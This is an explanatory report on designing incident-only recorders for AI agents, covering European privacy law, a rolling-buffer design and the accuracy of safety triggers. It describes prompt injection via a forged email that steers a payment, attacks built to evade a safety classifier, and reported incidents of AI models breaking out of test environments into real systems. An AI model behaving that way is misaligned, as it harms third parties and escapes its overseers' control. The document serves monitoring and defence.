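In December 2024 the Swedish branch of Securitas, a security company, tested cameras that filmed its own staff as they drove. Of these cases, this is the closest to an agent that reports on its user. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2026) describes two functions. One recorded the inside of the car onto a memory card that held the latest 100 hours. When an event such as high g-forces occurred, it also saved short clips or stills, which were kept for 90 days. The other analysed the picture live for phone use, inattention, smoking, a missing seat belt or a covered camera. It warned the driver, and registered the event only if the driver didn't correct the behaviour within 10 to 20 seconds.

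Securitas's cameras recorded no sound, only technical installers could reach the full footage, and the company encrypted the clips. It had already tried information films, written rules and other sensors. IMY found the security adequate and saw some support for the claim that the cameras were necessary. It still found the scheme unlawful, because the employees' interest in not working under a continuous camera outweighed the company's interests. The employees depended on their employer and couldn't avoid the camera while driving. IMY also considered Securitas's legal duty to prevent accidents at work too general to justify such an intrusion. It issued only a reprimand because this was a short pilot, but it wrote that systematic unlawful surveillance of staff should normally lead to a substantial fine.

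The recording function ran only until 16 December 2024. When Securitas resumed the pilot from April to May 2025, it used only live detection, and IMY found this unlawful too. A system that continuously monitors an employee and keeps only the violations can therefore be illegal even without a recording loop.

### Rules for a pre-event window

The camera cases support the view that the property company's 20-step window counts as processing, even if its software overwrites the steps every three minutes. IMY required both a legal basis and a notice for footage that lasted one minute, because the GDPR has no exception for short-lived data. The Bundesgerichtshof mentioned a narrow exception in German constitutional law. Capturing data might not interfere with anyone's rights if a machine does so only for technical reasons and then deletes the data anonymously and without a trace. That might cover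 a check that reads a payment and immediately discards it, but it hardly fits a window kept so that someone can read it later.

The company must also justify the window's length, and there is no standard figure. One German regional court accepted video from a dashcam that permanently stored only 30 seconds, while IMY's figure of 15 seconds failed on appeal. The company can still use the reasoning from these cases. It should ask how far back the causes of this kind of incident usually lie, and how many uninvolved people a window of that length would record.

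The company would also have to pass a separate test for each purpose, such as using the window to check how the bookkeeper spends her time. SL failed that test for identification. SL could argue that an inspector in a crowded carriage can't adjust a camera for each purpose, but that argument would be weaker for the company because software can save different data for each trigger.

### Where an agent differs from a camera

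An agent encounters fewer people than a dashcam does, but it captures more about each of them because it reads their correspondence. The Bundesgerichtshof admitted the Magdeburg dashcam video partly because driving happens in public. It contrasted this with secretly recorded conversations, where an ordinary interest in evidence isn't enough to outweigh the speaker's rights. A tenant's email about her asthma is closer to a conversation than to driving in public. The comparison isn't exact, since people who send an email know that the recipient will have a copy. But the tenant had no reason to expect a second copy in a log, so the company shouldn't assume that a court would admit an unlawful agent log as readily as video of a collision.

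An agent's user appears in its log more often than anyone else. She is easy to inform, unlike a passer-by, and can switch the recorder off if the agent is her own. That removes much of the objection at home, but not in the office, where the bookkeeper is as dependent on her employer as the Securitas drivers were on theirs. A check on payments is narrower than a camera that keeps someone in view for a whole journey, but the difference shrinks as the agent takes over more of her work and the recorder checks more kinds of action.

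The duty to inform people also depends on how the company obtained their data. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) explains that Article 13 covers data a controller gathers by observing someone, while Article 14 covers data that come from other people. Article 13 would therefore apply to the bookkeeper, and probably to a tenant who writes to the company. Article 14 would apply to the neighbour whose dog the tenant complains about. The company could inform tenants through a notice on its website and in its email footer, but it would probably have to argue that informing the neighbour takes disproportionate effort.

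Unneeded details are easier to leave out of text than out of video. A camera can't film a dispute in a full carriage without filming other passengers, although software can blur them. An agent's recorder can store the payment, the rule and the source of the account number without storing the letters. A regulator who thought a still photograph was enough in Stockholm would presumably ask why the company needs to keep whole messages.

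The biggest difference is how far back the causes lie. The Bundesgerichtshof cited legal writers who think a limited span before a collision is usually enough to explain it. The wrong payment depended on an email from three days earlier, about 17,000 times as far back as IMY's 15 seconds.

This weakens the dashcam ruling as an argument for incident-only records. The court condemned continuous recording because a short clip would have served the driver's purpose with less intrusion. If a short record can't explain an agent's mistake, it doesn't serve the company's purpose, and the company can reasonably argue that it needs to keep more. But the company would still have to pass the weighing of interests, which Securitas failed even though its cameras may have been necessary. A list of where each memory entry came from would probably pass more easily than a three-day loop of everything the bookkeeper's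 agent read.

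## How would an agent save only violations on the device?

A program on a laptop can hold an agent's recent steps temporarily and save them only when it detects a violation, much as a triggered dashcam does with video. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and the OpenTelemetry project have each built or specified parts of such a recorder, mostly for other purposes.

### From buffer to file

The recorder belongs in the harness, because every model call and tool call passes through it. After each step, the recorder adds a copy of that step to a rolling buffer, a list of fixed length in the laptop's working memory. Suppose the buffer holds 50 steps instead of the 20 assumed so far. When step 51 arrives, the recorder deletes step 1. On Thursday the agent took a step about every nine seconds, so the buffer covers about seven and a half minutes. Nothing reaches the disk, provided the designer stops the operating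 system from moving the buffer there to free up memory.

The trigger can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a button. The laptop's payment check is a fixed rule. Anyone can see why such a rule fired, but it catches only the violations its author anticipated. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model that scores each step for trouble, can catch acts that nobody wrote a rule for. But it has to read everything the agent reads, and if it runs on the maker's servers, the user's letters leave the laptop. A button worked for Stockholm's ticket inspectors because they knew at once when a passenger threatened them. The laptop's owner would learn of the wrong payment only when the builder rang about his money, long after the buffer had overwritten the record. Any trigger will miss some violations and fire on some harmless acts.

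When the trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer so that new steps can't overwrite it, then adds the next ten steps as they happen. Those later steps show whether the agent noticed its mistake, told the user or paid a second invoice.

Before writing to disk, the recorder redacts unnecessary details, such as passwords and unrelated letters. It has to search the agent's output as well as the user's typing, because most of the secrets that *Soei* found were in the output. It then encrypts the file. If only the user has the key, the maker can't read the record even if it obtains a copy.

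Finally, the recorder sets an expiry date. Windows, which can save a memory snapshot when a program crashes, limits the number of snapshots instead. It keeps ten by default, according to Microsoft's *Collecting user-mode dumps*, and then replaces the oldest with each new one. That would be a poor rule for records of misuse, because a user could get rid of an unwelcome record by setting off the trigger ten more times.

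```
recent = empty list                  # working memory only
record = none

for each step in the session:
    add step to recent
    if recent has more than 50 steps: delete the oldest

    if record exists:
        add step to record
        steps_left = steps_left - 1

    if check(step) finds a violation:     # rule, classifier or button
        if record is none: record = copy of recent
        add the rule's name to record
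        steps_left = 10

    if record exists and (steps_left = 0 or session is ending):
        redact record
        encrypt record
        save record, to delete after 90 days
        record = none
```

In this sketch, a second violation during the ten extra steps extends the record. If the battery died in those 90 seconds, the record would be lost, so a more careful design would save an encrypted first copy as soon as the trigger fires. The recorder also has to run where the agent can't reach it, because an agent that can delete the user's files can also delete incident records, and hidden instructions in an email could lead it to do so.

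### A sample record

The record of Thursday's payment might look like this.

| Field | Sample value | What it adds to diagnosis | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place in the session | 12 November 2026, 16:58; session 64, step 1,187 | Lets an investigator match the record to the bank's entry | When the user was at her laptop |
| Versions | Model, harness and rule set | Shows whether other people with the same version have the same fault | Very little |
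| Rule broken | Payment to a new payee without approval | Explains why the record exists and lets a reader question the rule | A suggestion that someone did wrong, perhaps the user |
| Tool call | €4,200 to an account ending 0172; the bank accepted | Shows what the agent did | Her finances and someone else's account |
| Authority used | General permission to pay bills, given on 3 September; no approval for this payment | Separates an agent that exceeded its permission from a user who approved a mistake | How much she let the agent do, which her bank may call careless |
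| Data sources | Invoice 2291; memory entry 88, taken from email 5540 on Monday | Leads to the forged email without storing it | Little, unless the reader also has her mailbox |
| Window | 60 steps, redacted | Shows how the agent came to make the payment | Whatever else it handled in those nine minutes |
| Expiry | 10 February 2027 | Tells an investigator how long the record will last | Nothing; it limits the exposure from every other field |

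The data-sources field is the most useful one in this case, because it points back to Monday. But the harness can fill it in only if it recorded the memory entry's source on Monday, before anything had gone wrong. A recorder with this field therefore needs a small, always-on index, so it isn't strictly incident-only.

It is easy to overlook the need to record whether an agent had permission to act. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to AI models, lists fields for a tool's name, type, arguments and result, but none for the permission to make the call. Without that field, an investigator can see that the agent made a payment, but not whether the user had approved it.

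### How much the recorder saves

If each of Thursday's 1,200 steps takes up 8 kilobytes, the full-session log is 9.6 megabytes. The 50 steps up to and including the payment, plus the 10 after it, take up 480 kilobytes, or 5% of the session. The share saved depends on how often the trigger fires. Twenty violations spread evenly over the afternoon would fill twenty windows of 60 steps, so the device would save the whole session.

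The calculation also assumes that the recorder stores only the new text in each step. Eight kilobytes is roughly 1,300 words, enough for an email and some reasoning. But a harness typically sends the model much of the session so far with every call, and OpenTelemetry's field for a model's input holds that chat history. A recorder that saved the complete input for step 1,187 might therefore save a large part of the afternoon's session, and the window would do very little to limit what was kept.

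Even if the 5% figure is correct, it is a poor measure of privacy. The record would include the sister's medical news if the agent opened it two minutes before the payment and the redaction missed it, but not if the agent opened it an hour earlier.

### Logging actions without content

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Under its conventions for AI, which were still in development in April 2026, a program should by default record details such as the model, the length of the text, the tool and any error. It should record instructions, messages, outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls only if the developer opts in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are cost, regulation and the need for separate access controls.

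With those defaults, Thursday's log would cover every step but contain none of the letters. It would record that the agent used its payment tool, but not how much it paid or to whom. Nothing would mark the payment as a problem, because the error field is for operations that fail and this one succeeded.

For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the log. It also provides for a hook, a piece of the developer's own code that receives the full content of each call. The hook should run even for calls that the logging system skips to save space. A developer could put the rolling buffer in this hook and keep content out of the ordinary log.

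Apple has gone further on its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute, which handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, these servers have no general-purpose logging. The servers delete the user's data after answering, and only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" can leave them. Apple may collect the approximate size of a request, the features involved and the time it took, but not its content. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* reports that the company has published the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs, so outsiders can check it.

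A short list of permitted fields is safer than a filter that searches for sensitive text, because the filter lets through whatever it fails to recognise. An incident recorder could use such a list for anything it sends off the laptop. Apple's servers keep no user data, even for debugging, so if an agent's model ran on servers like these and made a serious mistake, nobody could check the laptop's record against a copy on the server.

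Apple lets users keep a record of what their devices send to these servers. On a Mac, the report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or the last seven days, and the user can switch it off or export it as a file. This is close to a rolling buffer that is saved only when the user presses a button, but it covers requests to AI models, not what an agent does with the answers.

### Crash reports

Crash reports are the closest thing most computer users have to an incident record. When a program fails, the computer saves a small snapshot of its memory, often called a minidump. It holds the reason for the crash and the stacks, which show what the program was doing at that moment. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, explains that minidumps normally leave out the heap, where a program keeps much of its data, to limit their size. They may still contain sensitive information. Microsoft's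 *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* warns that a snapshot may include parts of a file the user had open. Microsoft collects such snapshots only with extra permission, such as the user's choice to send optional diagnostic data.

Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, separates the count of crashes from the evidence about them. Mozilla's *Crash reports in Firefox for Desktop* describes a "crash ping" that contains only non-identifying details, such as the software version. Firefox sends it automatically unless the user has opted out. The full report includes fragments of memory and by default stays on the computer until the user chooses to send it. The user also decides whether to include the address of the page they were visiting.

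Mozilla finds that pings give a better estimate of how much harm a bug does, partly because it normally gets no reports of crashes in background processes. An agent's maker would face the same problem if it relied on users to send incident records. It could instead have the laptop send only a count of violations by rule and software version, and leave the 60-step window with the user.

Crashes are easier to record than bad payments. The operating system detects a crash when it happens, and the snapshot often contains enough to find the cause. The payment looked like a success, and its cause was three days old. Gathering new evidence after the event would help. Firefox does this by running short hardware tests after a crash, because Mozilla receives "a remarkable number" of reports that turn out to be due to bad hardware.

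An agent's recorder could do the same. When the payment triggered the recorder, it could follow the reference from the payment to the memory entry and then to Monday's email, and copy that email into the record while it was still in the inbox. The recorder would then store one message instead of all sixty that the agent read on Monday. This would work only where the harness had kept the reference, and it wouldn't find a source that had influenced the agent without leaving a trace in its memory.

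### Agent logs in Windows

Microsoft is building towards fuller records. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states the principle that agents must be able to log their activities, and that Windows should be able to verify them with a "tamper-evident audit log". Another goal is for all of an agent's actions to be observable and distinguishable from the user's, so Windows gives the agent its own account on the computer. The feature was a preview and off by default.

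By June 2026 Microsoft was preparing early previews of further tools for containing agents. One runs an agent in a separate Windows session and attributes everything it does there to the agent's identity, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). This would help an investigator tell whether the agent or the user had made the payment.

Microsoft's principles don't specify which fields the log should contain or how long Windows should keep them. A recorder that discarded all records of ordinary steps would fit badly with the goal of making all actions observable. It would fit better if it listed actions without their content and kept fuller records only for incidents. This combination would also provide the index needed for the data-sources field.

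### Who is responsible for a record that stays on the laptop?

Storing records on the device leaves no central collection for an attacker to steal, an advantage Apple also cites for its devices. But European law has no general exemption for data that stay on a device. The user's legal position depends on what she uses the agent for, and the maker's depends on what it decides about the data.

According to the GDPR's recitals, the household exemption covers only activity with no connection to professional or commercial work. If the woman with the roof used the same agent to invoice customers, the exemption would not cover her business records. Under the recitals, the GDPR also still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for household processing. The AEPD notes that domestic agents may raise compliance issues.

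A maker that never receives a record may still have duties, because the CJEU has held that a body can be a controller without access to the data. In a 2018 case, Jehovah's Witnesses took notes about the people they visited while preaching door to door. The court found that their religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes because it organised and encouraged the preaching. The Dutch regulator reached a different result for Tesla, holding car owners responsible for the footage.

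Neither case involved an agent, but together they suggest when an agent's maker might share responsibility for the records. If the maker supplies a recorder and the user chooses the rules, reads the records and deletes them as she likes, probably only she decides why the data exist. But if the maker sets the rules to catch people who misuse its product, and the user can't open the records or switch the recorder off, the maker is pursuing a purpose of its own. A regulator could then treat it as a joint controller, even if every record stays on the laptop.

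### Consent to store data on someone's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the European rule behind cookie banners, also requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there, whether or not the information is personal. The main exception covers storage that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

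The EDPB read the rule broadly in guidelines it finalised in 2024. A company stores information on a device if its software instructs the device to do so, for any length of time and even in working memory. On this reading, the rule covers the rolling buffer before any trigger fires. Sending a record over the network counts as access, so the rule would also apply to sending only a count of violations.

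Whether the recorder needs consent then depends on who wants it. If the user switches it on to protect herself against bad payments, it is part of the service she requested. If the maker includes it to study its product's failures, the maker would probably need consent, because the agent could sort her inbox without it. Security falls somewhere in between. In 2012 the EDPB's predecessor accepted that a website needs no consent for a cookie that detects repeated failed log-ins, because the cookie protects the service the user asked for. A similar argument supports a buffer that helps to detect hijacked payments, but the argument is weaker for a buffer used to find breaches of the maker's terms of use.

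In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the rule for personal data on people's devices into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Consent would still be required by default, but a new exception would cover storage needed to maintain or restore the security of a requested service or of the device used for it. The exception would probably cover a record of the forged email but not a record of a user breaking her own spending limit. Article 5(3) continues to apply as it stands unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

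### Work laptops

The user of an office laptop doesn't fully control the records stored on it. The property company can manage the bookkeeper's machine remotely and read what it stores. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) announced that IT administrators would be able to observe agents' actions with their usual event-log tools. Microsoft's Agent 365 service lets organisations discover and manage agents on Windows computers. It started with OpenClaw, and Microsoft planned to add others, including Claude Code. Likewise, a user can delete ordinary diagnostic data from her device, but Microsoft notes that her IT department might have a copy.

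The company can't use the household exemption, and consent is a weak basis because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. Under Article 5(3), the company would do better to argue that the recorder is strictly necessary for the agent it provides. That argument is more convincing for recording payments than for recording everything the bookkeeper types.

The employee also has to know about the recorder. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages on an account meant for work. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to privacy, in part because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages, or how extensively. For an incident recorder, the notice should explain which rules trigger a record, how much earlier activity the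 record contains and who can open it. In Germany, a works council also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

### A device that reports on its owner

The strongest privacy objection to an incident-only recorder applies even if the recorder stores very little. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. After about 30 matches, Apple could review the images and report the owner. Most phones would never have reported anything, but Apple delayed the plan after widespread criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

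*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a paper by fourteen security researchers including Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, argues that scanning on the device moves surveillance from what people share to what they keep, and that governments could press companies to search for other material. An agent's recorder is open to the same criticism and could examine more. Apple's system would have looked for copies of known pictures, whereas a classifier would have to interpret letters, purchases and questions about illness or debt. The maker could add a rule in a software update, and the laptop would then apply it to conversations the user thought were private.

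Other people may also get hold of the records. Police might seize the laptop, or an abusive partner might know the password. Either could then find the incidents without searching a full log.

These dangers are much smaller if the owner controls the recorder. In the US, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent, a court order or another listed ground to retrieve them. An agent's recorder could follow the same rule by giving the user the only key and letting her decide whether to send a record to her bank or the maker.

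A file that the user controls would work for accidents, where the user usually wants an explanation, but not for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster would delete it. A recorder that secretly reports him may also add little. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider already receives the fraudulent requests and can check them. If the model and harness run entirely on his own laptop, he may be able to remove the recorder. Secret reporting would add most on locked devices whose servers keep no user data, but people may have chosen those devices because the makers promised that nobody else would see their requests.

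## What happens when the trigger is wrong?

An incident-only recorder deletes everything its trigger doesn't flag, so if the trigger misses a violation, nobody can find it in the records later. When the trigger raises a false alarm, the recorder keeps a record of a session in which nobody broke a rule. People who know how a trigger works can also avoid setting it off.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, and 20 of them contain a violation. The trigger catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of sessions that contain none. It catches 18 violations and misses two, which leave no record. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,980 sessions. The company ends up with about 1,018 incident records, and about 98% of them concern no violation.

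This happens because violations are rare, and a more accurate trigger only partly helps. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,500 for even half of the records to be genuine. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of the flags from a detector of failed agent runs were correct on a test set where 87% of the runs had failed. At a setting that flagged 10% of successful runs and caught 63% of failed ones, only 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

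The 1,018 records are much better for privacy than a full log, because the devices have deleted 99% of the innocent sessions. But nearly everyone in the company's incident file did nothing wrong, and each record includes a rule that somebody supposedly broke. A record chosen at random has about a 1 in 57 chance of showing a real violation, so the company shouldn't treat a record as a finding against the bookkeeper. Someone needs to check the records promptly and delete the false ones. At five minutes per record, this would take about 85 hours and require reading parts of 1,000 innocent sessions.

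A missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. Suppose a tenant complains that the agent sent her medical details to a contractor, and the other evidence makes this as likely as not. With these figures, the absence of an incident record lowers the probability to about 9%, assuming the trigger is equally good at catching every kind of violation. If it catches 90% of violations overall but never detects those involving medical details, the missing record doesn't change the probability that her complaint is true.

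### How well can a model judge a session?

The 90% and 1% are invented, but several research groups have measured how well AI models recognise unsafe sessions. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 agent sessions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. They wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in some of them a risk planted early took effect only several turns later, as Monday's email did. Human reviewers checked all the labels. Each model then read the whole session and judged whether it was safe. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe sessions, but only 68.5% of its flags were right, which means it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Some models built as safety filters flagged very little, such as LlamaGuard3-8B, which caught 3.8% of the unsafe sessions.

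The models were also poor at identifying what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 chose the correct source of risk from eight categories in 33.6% of the unsafe sessions, and the correct type of failure from 14 categories in 13.5%. If a model like this filled in the "rule broken" field of an incident record, the field would often be wrong even when the alarm was justified.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on coding agents. They generated 9,429 sessions from 127 patterns of real incidents and marked the step at which each bad session went wrong. They scored the detectors on 216 held-out sessions, half of them bad. Each detector saw one step at a time, as a recorder's trigger would. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the bad sessions and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. A set of 847 text-matching rules caught 86.1% of the bad sessions but flagged 77.8%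 of the good ones. In the bad sessions, the rules fired on average five steps before anything had gone wrong.

The table applies these rates to the company's 100,000 sessions.

| Trigger | Test | Violations caught | Innocent sessions flagged | Result with 20 violations in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | None | 90% | 1% | 18 caught, 1,000 false alarms |
| GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | 87.1% | About 40% | 17 caught, 40,000 false alarms |
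| Gemini 3 Flash | Li and colleagues | 71.0% | About 18% | 14 caught, 18,000 false alarms |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Li and colleagues | 3.8% | About 0.6% | 1 caught, 600 false alarms |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Felicia and colleagues | 95.4% | 5.6% | 19 caught, 5,600 false alarms |
| 847 text rules | Felicia and colleagues | 86.1% | 77.8% | 17 caught, 78,000 false alarms |

The false-alarm figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. Both groups made their safe sessions resemble the unsafe ones, whereas most bookkeeping sessions look nothing like unsafe ones. But a trigger with few false alarms can still miss most violations. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which presents another model for judging agents' sessions, warns against relying on how often a trigger's flags are right. ShieldGemma-27B, another safety filter, made no false accusations on a benchmark called R-Judge, but it caught only 1% of the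 unsafe cases. A company using it would have an incident file free of false accusations but missing nearly all the violations.

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) made a larger comparison, running five judges on 5,219 sessions from four benchmarks. JEV, a model that answers fixed questions instead of writing an explanation, caught 79.2% of unsafe sessions on average, and 77.1% of its flags were right. GLM-5.2, a general language model, caught only 64.1%, but 91.9% of its flags were right. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, returned a usable verdict for only 58.8% of the sessions. A recorder needs a rule for sessions without a usable verdict, because saving them reduces privacy and deleting them may destroy evidence.

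Longer sessions were harder to judge. JEV's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct, fell from 85.2 for sessions of five to eight steps to 57.5 for sessions of more than 16. The longer sessions came largely from one difficult benchmark, so length may not be the only cause. Still, Thursday's session had 1,200 steps, far more than the 112 in the longest session in the comparison.

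A trigger can instead evaluate one action at a time, but then its errors add up over a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may run a command without asking the user. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If it checked all 1,200 of Thursday's steps at that rate, it would raise about five false alarms in one afternoon. Claude Code avoids much of this by letting low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once, but a recorder with the same classifier would save a file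 for every false alarm.

Raising the cutoff doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from three safety monitors and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the benchmark. True and false alarms often received similar scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. Their method ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. When a reviewer had time for only 27 alarms, reviewing those ranked highest by this method turned up about 23 false ones, compared with 12 using the monitors' scores. A company could use such a ranking to find and delete innocent people's records sooner. But the method learns from 40 known-safe sessions that raised no alarm, which a strictly incident-only recorder would have deleted.

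### Why saved records can't show the miss rate

If the company's staff read all 1,018 records, they can find the 18 genuine violations. They can also work out the false-alarm rate, provided the devices count how many sessions they ran. But they can't tell how many violations the trigger missed, because the 18 could be 90% of 20 violations or 10% of 180. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for agents in live use, likewise notes that the share of actions a filter blocks is not an estimate of its error rate. Estimating that rate requires examples with known labels or an independent review of a sample.

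The obvious solution is to keep a random sample of the sessions that the trigger didn't flag and have someone read them, but finding rare violations this way requires a very large sample. If a fraction *p* of these sessions contain a violation, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if reviewers find no violation in *n* sessions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

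By this rule, 3,000 sessions without a violation rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. The trigger could still have missed about 100 violations in 100,000 sessions, in which case its 18 catches would be only 15% of the total. Ruling out a miss rate above 2 in 100,000 would take about 150,000 sessions without a violation, more than the company ran. *SCARCE* (2026) calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% by plain sampling would take about ten million runs.

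A small random sample can therefore reveal that a trigger misses common violations, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. It also intrudes on privacy. Those 3,000 sessions would be three times as many as the trigger saved by mistake, and reviewers would need to read each one in full rather than a 60-step window.

### Finding the misses with less data

Synthetic tests need no personal data, so it makes sense to start with them. The company plants violations in artificial sessions and counts how many the trigger catches. With 1,000 planted cases and a catch rate of 90%, the result would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but only for violations like the planted ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user allowed. The two sets contain different kinds of misconduct,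 and with only 52 cases the second rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also collected the real cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test couldn't include actions that nobody noticed.

Synthetic tests can also be harder than real life. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to defeat the classifier, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warned against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

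Reports from users and other affected people can reveal misses that no one thought to test for. If a tenant's complaint turns out to be true and has no matching record, the company has found a miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But people also overlook a lot. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding task, and only 13.6% refused. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that a trigger misses few violations.

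OpenAI describes using models to search real conversations for signs in users' reactions that something has gone wrong, including problems the users hadn't noticed. A recorder could use these weaker signals as an additional trigger, for example when a user asks the agent to undo what it has just done. This would help only if the reaction came while the relevant steps were still in the buffer.

Where a classifier scores each session, the company can sample more efficiently by keeping more of the sessions that scored just below the cutoff. Suppose that both missed violations are among the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions that did not set off the trigger. Reading those 1,000 would find both, whereas 1,000 random sessions would have about a 2% chance of including either. Scores can be misleading, so *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026)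 divides the cases into bands by score and samples from every band, favouring cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. If a violation gets a very low score, it falls into the lowest band with nearly all the other sessions, and the rule of three still applies there.

The company can also limit how long it keeps each sampled session. For example, its devices could keep one full session in a hundred, encrypted, for a week. A reviewer would check whether the trigger had been right, add the result to a tally and delete the session. The company would review 1,000 of its 100,000 sessions this way. If the agent's maker combined the tallies of 150 such customers, it would have results from 150,000 sessions without holding their content. But the combined figure would be an average, which might hide that the trigger works badly for one kind of business. Each major change to the agent or the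 trigger would also make the older results less useful.

A second model could do most of the reading at little cost. In Wang and Gao's tests, JEV took about a second and cost about two hundredths of a cent per session. But if the second model also flagged 1% of innocent sessions, a person would still have to read about 1,500 of the 150,000. The second model might also miss the same problems as the first.

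The company could reasonably combine frequent synthetic tests, an easy way to complain, and a small sample that is weighted towards suspicious sessions and soon deleted. It would then have a fair idea of how well its trigger handles the violations it knows about, but it still couldn't claim a miss rate of 2 in 100,000.

### Violations that nobody was looking for

All these methods depend on a reviewer being able to recognise a violation on seeing it. Sometimes people work out what to look for only months later, when an incident-only recorder has already deleted the session.

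In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic, the partner that built the tests, nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed at the time.

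The search had also missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering files for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic reported in September that the wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Breaking into a stranger's systems was already wrong in January, but nobody had set up a check that would catch it in these tests. An incident-only recorder with January's rules would probably have kept no record of the four incidents. The stored transcripts also let Anthropic test newer safeguards on them, and it found that the auto-mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth.

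This is a strong argument for keeping full logs of tests. It is weaker for the bookkeeper's sessions, because Anthropic's tests had no access to customer data, whereas her agent's logs are full of tenants' letters. If wanting to apply rules that nobody has written yet were reason enough to keep logs, it would justify keeping everything forever, which the CJEU's ruling against Meta does not allow. But Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that was planted bit by bit.

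Some harms don't appear in any single session. Suppose the property company's helpdesk agent answers tenants with foreign names a little more slowly than others. Each reply is polite and breaks no rule, so no trigger fires, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares thousands of sessions. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, and then depend on reports from those affected to discover them. A periodic statistical check on response times would catch this case without storing any letters, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

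### Recording every payment

Many of these problems disappear if the trigger doesn't have to judge whether anything is wrong. A rule that saves a short record of every payment depends on whether the agent used its payment tool, which the harness already tracks. There are no false alarms in the usual sense, because every record concerns a payment. The records also don't imply wrongdoing, so the bookkeeper doesn't end up with a file of suspected violations for doing her job.

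Misses become easier to count as well. The company can compare its records with its bank statement, and any agent payment that appears only on the statement is a miss. This would reveal, for example, payments the agent made by typing card details into a web page, which the rule doesn't detect. The company doesn't need a random sample or the rule of three, because the bank keeps an independent list of the same payments.

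If 4% of the 100,000 sessions include a payment, saving a record of every payment leaves the company with at least 4,000 records instead of 1,018. But each record can be much smaller than a 60-step window, with just the amount, the payee, the approval and the source of the account number.

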